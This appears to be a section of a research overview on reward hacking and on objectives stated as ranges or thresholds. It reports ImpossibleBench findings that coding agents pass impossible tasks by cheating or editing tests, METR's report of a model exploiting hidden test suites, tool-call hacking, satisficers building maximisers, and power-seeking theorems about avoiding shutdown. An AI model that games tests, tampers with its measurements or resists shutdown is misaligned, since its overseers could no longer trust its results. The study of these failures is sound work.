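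A bound can also become too strict. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues tuned a length penalty to keep answers close to their initial length. The resulting model won only 60.4% of comparisons, fewer than the model trained without a penalty. The gold score rose slightly with length for that family of models, so longer answers were not just padding. The initial length was probably a poor guide to the right length for a better model.

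The relationship between several measures can also change. *CONCUR* (2026) tracked how far secondary rewards agreed with the primary one while Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on several tasks. In mathematics, coding and instruction following, the secondary rewards mostly repeated the primary one during the first 20 steps. In writing, the share of the secondary signal that contradicted the primary reward's ranking grew to more than half during training.

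Using a joint proxy point assumes that the relationship between the proxy scores and true quality stays the same during training. The surface in the dialogue experiment combined measurements from different stages of training, so it predicted one quality for a given pair of scores regardless of when the policy reached it. If the same pair can accompany good writing early in training and poor writing later, no fixed pair of thresholds will be right throughout. The designer would have to measure quality again as training proceeds, which would require more checks against the true objective.

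## Rewards known only to lie within an interval

Because checking against the true objective takes a lot of resources, most training relies on scores that may be wrong by an unknown amount. A designer can represent this uncertainty with an interval-valued reward instead of a single score.

Sometimes the bounds come directly from people. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most people find it extremely hard to put exact numbers on the strength of their preferences, and that a full reward function needs a number for every action in every state. Someone who can't decide whether a tidy desk is worth 6 points or 7 may still be sure it is worth more than 5.

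Limited preference data also leave rewards uncertain. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example with three possible answers whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain a single comparison, in which someone preferred the first answer to the second. This provides no information about the third answer, so its reward could lie anywhere within the limits the designer assumed at the start.

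A third source is disagreement between reward models. A designer can train several models and use their lowest and highest scores for an answer as its interval. But these scores have no natural zero, so one model may score two answers 1 and 2 while another scores them 101 and 102. The first answer's interval would then be [1, 101]. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) solve this in *Helping or Herding?* with a small training penalty that pushes the two scores in each compared pair to add up to zero. Both models would then score the answers roughly −0.5 and 0.5.

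### Choosing between two uncertain options

Suppose option A has a reward somewhere in [5, 7] and option B has one in [2, 11], and the two vary independently. Three common rules compare them as follows:

| Rule | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest midpoint | 6 | 6.5 | B |
| Highest worst case | 5 | 2 | A |
| Lowest worst regret | 6 | 5 | B |

Regret is the difference between what the agent gets and what the best option would have given it. If the agent picks A, its regret is greatest when A is worth 5 and B is worth 11, a difference of 6. If it picks B, its regret is greatest when B is worth 2 and A is worth 7, a difference of 5. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest, which here is B.

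For whole policies, the worst regret of π is

max over r in R, max over π′ of [ J_r(π′) − J_r(π) ]

where R is the set of reward functions that might be correct and J_r is the expected total under reward function r. If the chosen policy has a worst regret of 5, no other policy can beat it by more than 5, whichever reward function in R turns out to be right. Regan and Boutilier prefer this rule to the worst-case rule, which they consider too conservative. The worst-case rule can reject a policy because of a reward function under which every policy does badly.

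A policy can also randomise. An agent that picks B with probability 6/11 and A otherwise has a worst-case expected regret of about 2.7, compared with 5 if it always picks B.

However, minimax regret can change its choice between two options when the agent discovers a third that it would never take. Suppose the agent discovers option C, with a reward in [0, 11]. The worst regrets are now 6 for A, 9 for B and 11 for C, so the rule switches from B to A, even though the agent has learned nothing new about either. This is a problem for a capable agent that keeps finding new options, because each discovery could change its choice between familiar ones. The worst-case rule picks A with or without C.

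### Narrowing the intervals with questions

If the designer can answer questions, the answers can narrow the original intervals. In the example with A and B, the agent might ask whether B is worth at least 6.5, the midpoint of its interval. If the answer is yes, B lies in [6.5, 11], and picking B has a worst regret of only 0.5. If the answer is no, B lies in [2, 6.5], and picking A has a worst regret of 1.5. Asking whether A is worth at least 6 would help less, leaving a worst regret of 4 or 5, depending on the answer.

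Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions of this kind. People who find them too abstract can instead choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, which gives the same information. One strategy is to ask next about the reward with the widest interval. Another is to multiply each interval's width by how often the action occurs, either under the current minimax-regret policy or under the rival policy that causes its worst regret, and ask about the reward with the largest product. This directs questions to rewards that could change the decision.

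The tests used 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The strategy that took frequency into account found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width, so most of the uncertainty didn't matter for the decision. Asking about the widest interval shrank the total to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources to servers, about 200 questions, covering only about 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action, brought regret almost to zero.

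A simulated user answered all of these questions correctly, and the true rewards always lay within the original bounds. A person could misjudge a bound and exclude the true reward, and the guarantee on regret would then no longer hold.

Computing minimax regret exactly is also slow. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010), Regan and Boutilier speed it up by considering only policies that are optimal for at least one possible reward function. A small subset of these often gives a close approximation. Their *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* adds and removes policies from the subset as answers about the reward come in. A language model can produce far too many responses to bound individually, so researchers who train language models usually get their intervals from reward models.

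### Ensembles of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested groups of reward models, called ensembles, in a set-up based on Gao and colleagues' experiments. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the "gold" scores. In the main experiments, each ensemble had five proxy models with 44 million parameters each. All five learned from the same data and differed only in the random starting values of their scoring layer and the order in which they saw the examples. Coste and colleagues also ran a version in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement between human judges.

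They compared the average of the five scores with two more cautious combinations:

worst case = min Rᵢ

uncertainty-weighted = mean(Rᵢ) − λ · variance(Rᵢ)

Suppose the five models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another 2.5. The first answer has the higher average, 3 against 2.5, even though four of the five models score the second higher. The second has the higher worst-case score, 2.5 against 2. With λ at 0.5, the first answer's variance of 4 lowers its uncertainty-weighted score to 1, while the second's stays at 2.5.

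Under the variance penalty, unlike the minimum, raising one model's score can lower the combined score. If the fifth model's score for the first answer rises from 7 to 12, the average rises to 4, but the uncertainty-weighted score drops to −4. With this λ, raising a model's score lowers the combined score once that model is more than 1 point above the average. The penalty therefore works somewhat like an upper bound on disagreement. It does not limit the score itself, since an answer that all five models scored 12 would have a combined score of 12.

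With best-of-n sampling, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation at up to 12,500 samples per prompt, but averaging did over-optimise when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Under PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably hurt performance. Coste and colleagues also found that, during training with noisy labels, disagreement between the models, measured as variance, rose about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the average, but only by about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule.

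These experiments suited ensembles well. Random labelling mistakes probably affect models with different seeds somewhat differently, so the models tend not to overrate the same answers. But if human judges consistently favoured long answers, every model would learn to favour them.

### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in the same year, using human judgements for two of their three tasks. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separate pretraining runs. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time.

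Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In a summarisation test with the largest proxy models, best-of-n sampling beat the original model 90% of the time with a pretraining ensemble, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% with a single reward model. Taking the minimum score across an ensemble generally did worse than taking the mean or median.

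Reinforcement learning still found exploits that worked on every member of the ensemble. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were formatted as lists, compared with roughly 50% of the model's answers after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length in one task. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

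A simple model shows why the interval gives no warning of such exploits. Suppose each reward model's score is

Rᵢ = V + S + Eᵢ

where V is the true value, S is an error that all the models share and Eᵢ is an error specific to one model. If the specific errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of five scores averages 1.16 below V + S. Now suppose every model gives lists 2 points too many. The lower bound for a list is then on average 0.84 above its true value, so the true value typically lies below the whole interval. Adding models lowers the minimum slightly but leaves S unchanged.

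Even when the models' errors are independent, strong optimisation can select answers that every model overrates. If each model is equally likely to overrate or underrate an answer, all five will overrate about one answer in 32, or about 31 in a sample of 1,000. Choosing the answer with the highest lower bound tends to favour these answers.

Later work has mostly tried to make ensembles more diverse or have them use fewer computing resources. The methods reviewed in *UMM-RM* (2025) include ensembles that share most of one network but have several scoring layers, and ensembles that add a small set of trained parameters for each member. The second type appears to limit reward hacking better. Another method, like WARM, averages the models' parameters into a single model. That model gives only one score, so the information about disagreement is lost.

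### Pessimism limited by the data

Liu and colleagues don't train an ensemble. Their method imagines an adversary that chooses the reward function, but has to pay for contradicting the preference data. Leaving out a KL penalty, the policy π solves

max over π, min over r of { η · [ J_r(π) − J_r(base) ] + L(r) }

Here J_r(base) is the expected reward of a baseline policy, L(r) measures how badly r fits the recorded comparisons, and η sets the strength of the pessimism. The method penalizes the adversary more as the fit of its chosen reward function gets worse, whereas a strict interval allows any reward inside it and excludes the rest.

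The adversary must also choose one reward function for the whole policy, whereas Coste and colleagues take the lowest score separately for each answer. Suppose two models score a policy's answer to one prompt 0 and 4, and its answer to another prompt 4 and 0. Taking the lowest score for each answer gives an average of 0, although the policy's average is 2 under either model. The method can therefore give a policy a lower average than any single model in the ensemble would.

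This problem would be difficult to solve directly, but Liu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it reduces to Direct Preference Optimization plus a term that rewards imitating baseline answers, for which they use the preferred answers in the data. In their three-answer example, ordinary Direct Preference Optimization only requires that the second answer have zero probability, so it may give half the probability to the worthless third answer. Adding the imitation term moves all the probability to the first answer.

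In tests on two models with about 7 billion parameters each, GPT-4 chose the method's answers over those from ordinary Direct Preference Optimization in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. Each figure comes from 150 examples, so chance could explain either one. Benchmark scores also improved, though sometimes only slightly.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the word "provably" might suggest. It assumes that the true reward is one of the functions the adversary can choose, and that the data cover the behaviour of the good policy used as a benchmark. The bound on the performance gap shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, but it also includes the factor (1 + eᴿ)², where R is the largest possible reward. When R is 5, the bound is informative at 95% confidence only with more than 20 million comparisons, so the practical case for the method depends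 on experiments.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement within the agent with disagreement among the people who judge it. The agent has five separate estimates of each action's value, and three simulated annotators rate the reward. The method, UARD, gives each action the score

J = μ / (1 + λ(α · σ_m + β · σ_h))

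where μ is the average estimate, σ_m is the standard deviation of the agent's estimates and σ_h is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings. With Singha's settings (λ = 2, α = β = 0.5), an action with an average of 8 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 scores 8 / (1 + 1 + 2) = 2. The agent would prefer a certain 3.

The main test took place on small grids where reaching the goal earned 10 points and entering a trap earned 4, although the traps were truly harmful. On a 10 × 10 grid, UARD entered traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 times for a standard learning algorithm, a reduction of 93.6%. Tests on another grid varied the parts of the method:

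| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 16.2 |
| Both kinds of disagreement measured but not used for discounting | 13.5 |
| Discounting by annotators' disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounting by the agent's disagreement only | 4 |
| Full method | 0 |

Measuring uncertainty thus helped little until it affected the choice of action. But the test was designed so that the annotators' ratings were noisiest at the traps. In the detailed set-up, one annotator's noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 there and 0.2 elsewhere. The test shows that an agent can avoid exploits when annotators disagree most about them. It provides no evidence that real exploits cause disagreement, and the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments did not.

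Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. Singha reports 274 trap visits for UARD on the 10 × 10 grid in one comparison and 10 in another. On the smallest grid, the agent's true return was −4.0, exactly what it would earn by wandering for all 40 permitted steps without reaching the goal or a trap. Yet its observed return was 9.1, which would be typical of an agent that reached the goal. It is therefore unclear whether UARD learned the task or only avoided the traps.

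Another problem with the formula is that it favors uncertain actions when values are negative. Dividing an average of −4 by 4 gives −1, so the agent would choose that uncertain action over one known to be worth −2. Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty avoids this, because more uncertainty then always lowers the score.

### A lower bound is still a score to maximise

Each of these methods replaces an uncertain reward with a more cautious number and then maximises it. The minimum of five scores is still a point reward function, so the earlier results about hackable proxies apply to it. A cautious proxy may be harder to exploit, but these methods set no level at which the agent stops trying to increase it.

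If five cameras watch the floor, the cleaning robot can no longer raise its worst-case score by blocking one of them. But laying the mat hides all ten patches of dirt from every camera, and a sixth camera would help only if it could see under the mat. With the mat down, all five cameras give a score of 10, so the interval is [10, 10]. The robot would then choose the mat over sweeping whether it used the worst case, the midpoint or minimax regret.

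A target range differs from an interval-valued reward, even when the two have the same bounds. If the target range for a measured result is [5, 7], a result of 8 is unacceptable. But an option with a reward in [8, 9] is better than one with a reward in [5, 7] under all three rules. Gathering more information can narrow the interval for an uncertain reward without changing what the designer wants, whereas narrowing a target range changes the task.

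### Target ranges for uncertain results

A designer can combine reward intervals with a target range by accepting an option only if its whole interval lies within the range. With a threshold of 4, option A, whose reward lies in [5, 7], is certainly good enough, while option B, in [2, 11], might not be. The agent can take A, or ask whether B is worth at least 4. If it is, both options are acceptable, and the agent can choose between them using a reference policy instead of picking the one with the higher lower bound.

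Checking whether B meets the threshold may require fewer questions than finding the best option. The agent needs only one answer for this check, however many other options exist, but it would have to compare B with all of them to show that B is the best.

Singha describes a version of UARD that hands over the decision when uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold, and suggests dividing uncertainty by the size of the expected reward. Using half an interval's width as the uncertainty and its midpoint as the expected reward, the ratio is 0.17 for A and 0.69 for B. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent could take A by itself but would have to consult someone before taking B.

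With an ensemble, the designer could require every model's score to fall within a band, perhaps with the proxy point as its upper limit. None of these studies tested such a rule, but its benefit would depend on how often the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five models gives a bad answer an acceptable score 30% of the time. The rule would accept a bad answer only 0.24% of the time if the models' errors were independent, but 30% of the time, the same as with a single model, if their errors always coincided.

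## How objectives stated as ranges are still gamed

Bad work can also pass for reasons other than mistakes that all the reward models share. A range restricts the measured result, and an agent can often get a measurement within the range without doing acceptable work.

### Exploits that score inside the range

An upper bound excludes only exploits with implausibly high scores, and many exploits have ordinary scores. In software tests, for example, a program either passes or fails, so a coding agent gains nothing by exceeding the standard, but it can still gain by cheating to reach it.

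*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this kind of cheating with tasks that have no honest solution. It took 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and used a language model to make the tests contradict the instructions. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer, such as 5 where the instructions imply 4. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers to the same question. The prompt told agents to put the instructions first, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to edit the tests. Any pass therefore counts as cheating, and the ideal score is zero.

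GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 each passed about half of the conflicting tasks. Cheating was less common on a set of 103 self-contained programming problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting versions of these problems from 92% to 1%, but a similar change on SWE-bench only reduced it from 66% to 54%.

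These rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where they may find an honest solution first. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, and suggest that even cheating may require an agent to understand a complicated codebase. Cheating therefore may not make up a larger share of passing results as tasks get harder, even though honest solutions become rarer, as they did in the earlier example with a rising threshold.

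One remedy is to give the agent an acceptable way to report failure. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Performance on the original benchmark fell only slightly. The option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. A designer who sets a target range could accept an honest report that the range can't be met, and watch for agents that use these reports to avoid difficult work.

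Newer models still exploit pass/fail tests, often enough to make some capability measurements unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended mostly on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
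|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It counts exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment and using strategies the task forbids as cheating. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but notes that prompts and task instructions can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

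Both studies show that agents will game a standard even when exceeding it brings no benefit. But neither tested an agent designed to sample options from ordinary human behaviour and take the first acceptable one, roughly as a quantilizer does. Such an agent might cheat far less, because most human programmers rarely fake a test result.

### Changing the measurement instead of the result

Some agents in the ImpossibleBench experiments edited the tests instead of the faulty code. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did this in more than 79% of their successful cheats on the conflicting tasks, even though the prompt explicitly forbade it. A heating controller could similarly warm its temperature sensor instead of the room.

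A range can make sensor tampering harder to notice. If reward keeps rising with the temperature reading, an agent that controls the sensor has a reason to report 1,000 degrees, which anyone checking the records would question. If the acceptable range is 19 to 21 degrees, the agent can report 20, which looks normal. An upper bound helps against exploits that produce extreme scores, but not against an agent that can choose its score.

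An overly strict bound on success can also force an agent to tamper. Suppose honest heating keeps the reading in the band 97% of the time, while tampering always keeps it there. An agent that maximises the probability of an acceptable reading will tamper. If the designer accepts any policy that succeeds at least 95% of the time, both policies pass, and the choice between them depends on the agent's selection rule. But if honest heating succeeds only 90% of the time, only tampering meets the bound.

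The most direct defence is to prevent the agent from tampering with the measurement. Zhong and colleagues let agents read the tests but restored the originals before scoring, so edits had no effect on the score. This kept performance on honest tasks high and worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests. It did not stop agents from writing code that behaved differently when it detected a test.

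A designer can also check whether the measurement responds when the world changes. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to research agents that search for documents before answering questions. Training usually rewards these agents for correctly formatted searches and correct final answers. An agent can earn both rewards by running a search, ignoring the results and answering from memory, which the paper calls "tool-call hacking".

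Ma and colleagues' method requires the agent to state whether each search result was useful and to cite it if so. Because an agent can also cite a result without using it, the method alters the evidence and checks whether the agent's judgement changes. If the agent's confidence that a passage is useful falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the supporting content is removed, it receives a reward of 0.6, and if its confidence doesn't change, it receives nothing. They report that the full method reduces tool-call hacking, but it also rewards valid citations and answers that agree with the evidence, so the improvement can't be attributed to altering the evidence alone.

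The equivalent check for a heating controller is to open a window without warning. If the sensor still reads exactly 20 degrees in a cold draught, it is probably not measuring the room's temperature.

### Raising the probability from 99% to 99.9%

An agent that earns a reward of 1 inside the range and 0 outside it can keep gaining by raising its probability of success. Suppose each heater independently breaks down in 1% of winters. One heater gives a 99% chance of a warm winter, two give 99.99%, and three give 99.9999%. Since the reward leaves out the cost of heaters, adding another always raises the agent's expected reward.

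Uncertainty about the measurement has the same effect. The agent can never be completely sure that the room is warm enough, so it could go on buying thermometers. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011) describes an agent with a capped reward that keeps recounting the paperclips it has already made.

Even a small penalty for each heater can stop this, because each addition helps much less than the one before. If every heater reduces the reward by 0.001, the second is worth adding, since it raises the probability of success by 0.0099. The third raises it by only 0.000099, so the agent stops at two. But this works only for actions that the designer has penalised. If the agent can take a neighbour's heater without penalty, it has a reason to take it.

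The other remedy is to bound the probability itself. A controller that needs only a 95% chance of success can stop at one heater. Similarly, Armstrong's satisficer aims for an expected total of nine paperclips, so it can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten.

A target of at least a 95% chance of success allows an agent to stop at 95% but doesn't require it to. A heating controller that acquires twenty heaters also meets the target. Adding an upper limit of 99% wouldn't prevent this, because the controller could keep all twenty heaters and turn them off on a random 3% of occasions, succeeding about 97% of the time. Limiting the number of heaters would address the problem more directly, although the controller might get round that limit too, for example by persuading someone else to own them.

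The designer also has to decide when to apply the bound. If the estimated probability must never fall below 95%, then, as Armstrong points out in the comments on his post, an agent could blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target, so that no new information could lower its estimate. Someone other than the agent therefore needs to check how often the room is really warm. This would also reveal an agent whose estimates are unintentionally wrong, such as one that expects to succeed 95% of the time but succeeds only 80% of the time.

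A bound on probability works best when ordinary behaviour can meet it comfortably. If the designer requires a 99.5% probability of success and one heater gives only 99%, the controller has to acquire another heater. The bound was supposed to remove the pressure to gather resources, but in this case it creates that pressure.

### Satisficers that build maximisers

Armstrong's main argument is that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser even when its own target is modest. If U is the quantity it cares about, then in general

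E[U, if the agent maximises U] ≥ E[U, if the agent satisfices U]

because a maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected value, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. Any target that a satisficer can reach is therefore also within reach of a maximiser with the same abilities. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and changing its code is easy, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest way to meet the target. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless designers explicitly rule this out.

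The argument assumes that the agent can change its own code or build another agent, and that the maximiser would be just as competent. It also assumes that nobody penalises the agent for being a maximiser, an exception Armstrong mentions. It shows that a satisficer could accept becoming a maximiser, but not that it would prefer to. Whether satisficers are equally likely to be dangerous therefore also depends on how they choose among plans that meet the target.

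In one example, though, a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. A commenter on the post imagines a game-show contestant, Sally, whose target is an expected total of nine paperclips. The show begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she turns those down, ten. Sally knows that after winning she would accept the nine, because nine meets her target, so her expected total is only 8.5. If she makes herself a maximiser before the toss, she will turn down the nine and take ten, which raises her expected total to 9.

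Sally's problem arises because she applies her original target again at every decision. An agent that commits to a complete plan can plan to refuse the nine. The aspiration algorithm from Dima and colleagues would also solve the problem by raising the target to ten after a win, to make up for the eight after a loss. Neither agent needs to rewrite itself, and both can still use a safer rule to choose among plans that meet the target.

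Another commenter objects that Armstrong's argument wouldn't apply to a two-sided band. A satisficer that must keep the expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11 has a good reason not to become or build a paperclip maximiser, which would far exceed the upper limit. Armstrong replies that such an agent is already a maximiser of a reward that is 1 inside the band and 0 outside it.

The band excludes a paperclip maximiser. But Armstrong's inequality holds for the band's 0-or-1 reward as well as for U, so a satisficer that needs a 95% chance of success could build a machine that maximises that chance. That machine would have the same incentive to gather resources as the controller with twenty heaters.

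A band on the probability, such as 95% to 99%, doesn't prevent this either. It rules out one dangerous plan but allows a less obvious one, in which the satisficer builds the machine and leaves it switched off 3% of the time. A quantilizer's limit offers better protection because it applies to the plan itself and not just to its result.

One commenter adds that a maximiser built for a limited task might keep running unsupervised after the satisficer has reached its target. Delegation would then be worse than the satisficer's modest target suggests, so a designer should limit both what any subordinate agent produces and how long it can run.

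### Power-seeking without maximisation

An agent may tend to keep its options open even if it never builds a maximiser. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves this for many kinds of agents, including satisficers. A decision rule is "retargetable" if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. When staying active leads to more possible outcomes than shutting down does, a retargetable rule tends to choose staying active under most goals.

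Their illustration is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. A ghost can kill the player immediately, or the player can survive and reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. The table shows how many of the six make survival more likely than death under each rule. The last row gives the same count for a two-sided band.

| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Equal chances | Death more likely |
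|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose the lowest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among values of at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose at random among values from 3 to 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Only the ending worth 5 falls within the band, and that ending is one of the two fruits in four of the six assignments. The band therefore favours the fruits two to one, as maximisation does. This follows from a general theorem in the paper that covers any rule that chooses solely by the options' expected values.

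The tendency to avoid shutdown becomes stronger as more outcomes require the agent to keep running. Suppose one outcome requires the agent to shut down and 1,000 require it to keep running. The agent chooses at random among the outcomes whose values fall inside a band, and at least one always does. Averaged over every way of assigning the same set of values to the outcomes, the probability that it chooses shutdown is 1 in 1,001, however wide the band is.

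The theorem assumes that the larger set of outcomes contains copies of the smaller set, so that swapping their values turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying active. It also counts all the reassigned goals equally, but designers don't choose goals by shuffling values, and a careful designer might always give shutdown an acceptable value. "Power-seeking" here means moving towards situations from which the agent can reach many outcomes, such as staying alive in a game, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent will try to take control from people. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that it doesn't prove that developers will build power-seeking agents, and that such agents wouldn't be worrying if they shared human interests.

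The theorem may not apply to an agent with a target range if the agent also takes a reference policy into account. For example, the result for quantilizers covers only those that start from a uniform distribution. Suppose the reference policy leads to the ghost 80% of the time and to each fruit 10% of the time, and the agent accepts values of at least 3. In four of the six assignments, the ghost and one fruit are both acceptable, and the agent chooses the ghost 89% of the time, so death is now more likely than survival under most goals. This property would be useful if the ghost were replaced with an orderly shutdown.

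The band from 3 to 7 prevents this correction because it accepts only one ending. A designer who relies on a reference policy for safety therefore has to make the range wide enough for the policy to choose among several acceptable options.

A weak agent may not seek power because it can't carry out the necessary plan. Turner and Tadepalli discuss DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, which can't learn to leave the first room of the difficult exploration game *Montezuma's Revenge*. No change in its reward will make it explore the rest of the level. A better explorer can learn to leave, and would have a reason to do so under many goals. Tests on weak agents are therefore poor evidence that an objective stated as a range will prevent power-seeking in stronger ones.

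### Effort at the boundary

A threshold rewards small improvements just below it and gives no credit for improvements elsewhere. English emergency departments are a well-measured human example. Locker and Mason (2005) recount in *Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments* that the government originally promised that by 2004 nobody would wait more than four hours from arrival to admission, transfer or discharge. It then allowed for clinical exceptions by requiring hospitals to meet the limit for 98% of patients. In 2010 it lowered the requirement to 95%.

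Hospitals had strong incentives to meet the target of treating 95% of patients within four hours. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results, according to *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019). In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week was fined about $300 for every patient who waited more than four hours, while the average payment for treating a patient was $140. If a hospital saw 1,000 patients in a week and treated 949 in time, it owed about $15,300. Treating one more patient in time reduced the fine to zero. The fine for a patient who waited ten hours was the same as for one who waited five.

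Gruber and colleagues found a very large spike in departures right at four hours. *Not all waits are equal* similarly found that admissions and discharges rose between two and four hours and then declined rapidly. The median stay was 223 minutes, 17 minutes below the four-hour limit.

Gruber and colleagues estimated the target's effects by inferring from the observed waiting times how they would have been distributed without the spike. They calculated that the policy shortened waits by 21 minutes, or 8%, for the patients it affected. Those who left before the limit but would otherwise have stayed past it left 59 minutes earlier on average. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients. The additional admissions used few hospital resources, which suggests that many were made only to meet the four-hour limit. Government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%.

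This looks like gaming, and *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care; a review study* records well-publicised criticism that the target led to cheating and unreliable data. But Gruber and colleagues also estimate that deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients. They conclude that faster treatment saved these lives, because the reduction varied with the severity of patients' conditions, which affected how much the target shortened their waits. The reduction did not vary with crowding on the wards, which affected how much the target increased admissions. The version published in 2023 reports the same 21-minute and 14% effects.

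These estimates depend on the assumption that the patients moved to the earlier side of the limit resembled other patients. Gruber and colleagues found little difference in observable characteristics, but they had no systematic data from before the target, and their method doesn't capture the longer-term effects of changes such as new tracking software. Still, the example suggests that a threshold can improve the true objective despite obvious gaming, at least when the measure is closely connected to that objective, as waiting time was here because delay harmed patients.

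Interviews with managers, doctors and regulators suggested that hospitals also tried to get as many patients as possible through within four hours, rather than stopping at the required percentage. A designer may intend 95% as an acceptable level, but the people or systems pursuing it may still maximise the percentage.

An AI agent that saves effort by staying near a boundary is also vulnerable to measurement errors. Suppose the acceptable temperature is 19 to 21 degrees, and the sensor reads half a degree too high. A controller that saves fuel by holding the reading at 19 keeps the room at 18.5, which is below the range. One that aims for 20 keeps the room at 19.5, which is within it. A safety margin can prevent this failure, and a penalty that rises gradually near the limit can discourage the agent from staying close to it. Designers can also check for a spike in results just inside the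 limit, which would suggest that the agent is responding to the boundary itself.

### Checks that are harder to game

Hiding the tests from agents reduced cheating the most in the ImpossibleBench experiments. Their success rate on impossible tasks fell almost to zero, and most of the remaining passes came from code written to handle unexpected cases. But performance on the original tasks also fell. Honest programmers use tests to find out what they have misunderstood, so hiding the tests removes useful information as well as an opportunity to cheat.

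Hidden tests can also leak. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. Ordinary feedback reveals information too, since ten pass/fail verdicts can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities and detailed error messages can reveal much more. Zhong and colleagues found that, averaged over the models they tested, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. A designer may reasonably accept this increase in cheating during development, but would do better to keep the final check separate and use it only once.

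Several measures help if an exploit that satisfies one tends to fail another. Armstrong observes that a designer can combine two thresholds, N₁ and N₂, into a single requirement:

E[ min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂) ] > 0

This is stricter than requiring each average to exceed its threshold. Suppose both thresholds are 5, and the agent is equally likely to score 12 and 0 or 0 and 12 on the two measures. Both averages are 6, so each passes separately. But the smaller margin is always −5, so the combined requirement fails. Combining the measures this way prevents the agent from passing by alternating between failures. But the agent might still maximise or game the combined score, which is consistent with Armstrong's argument.

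A commenter replies that adding measures should make it harder for the agent to neglect something important, because the neglect would probably worsen at least one measured quantity. The hospital example gives this some support, since the extra admissions would not have shown up in waiting times alone, nor the fall in deaths in admissions alone. But adding measures helps little if they share the same flaw, as when the reward models in the ensembles all scored lists too highly.

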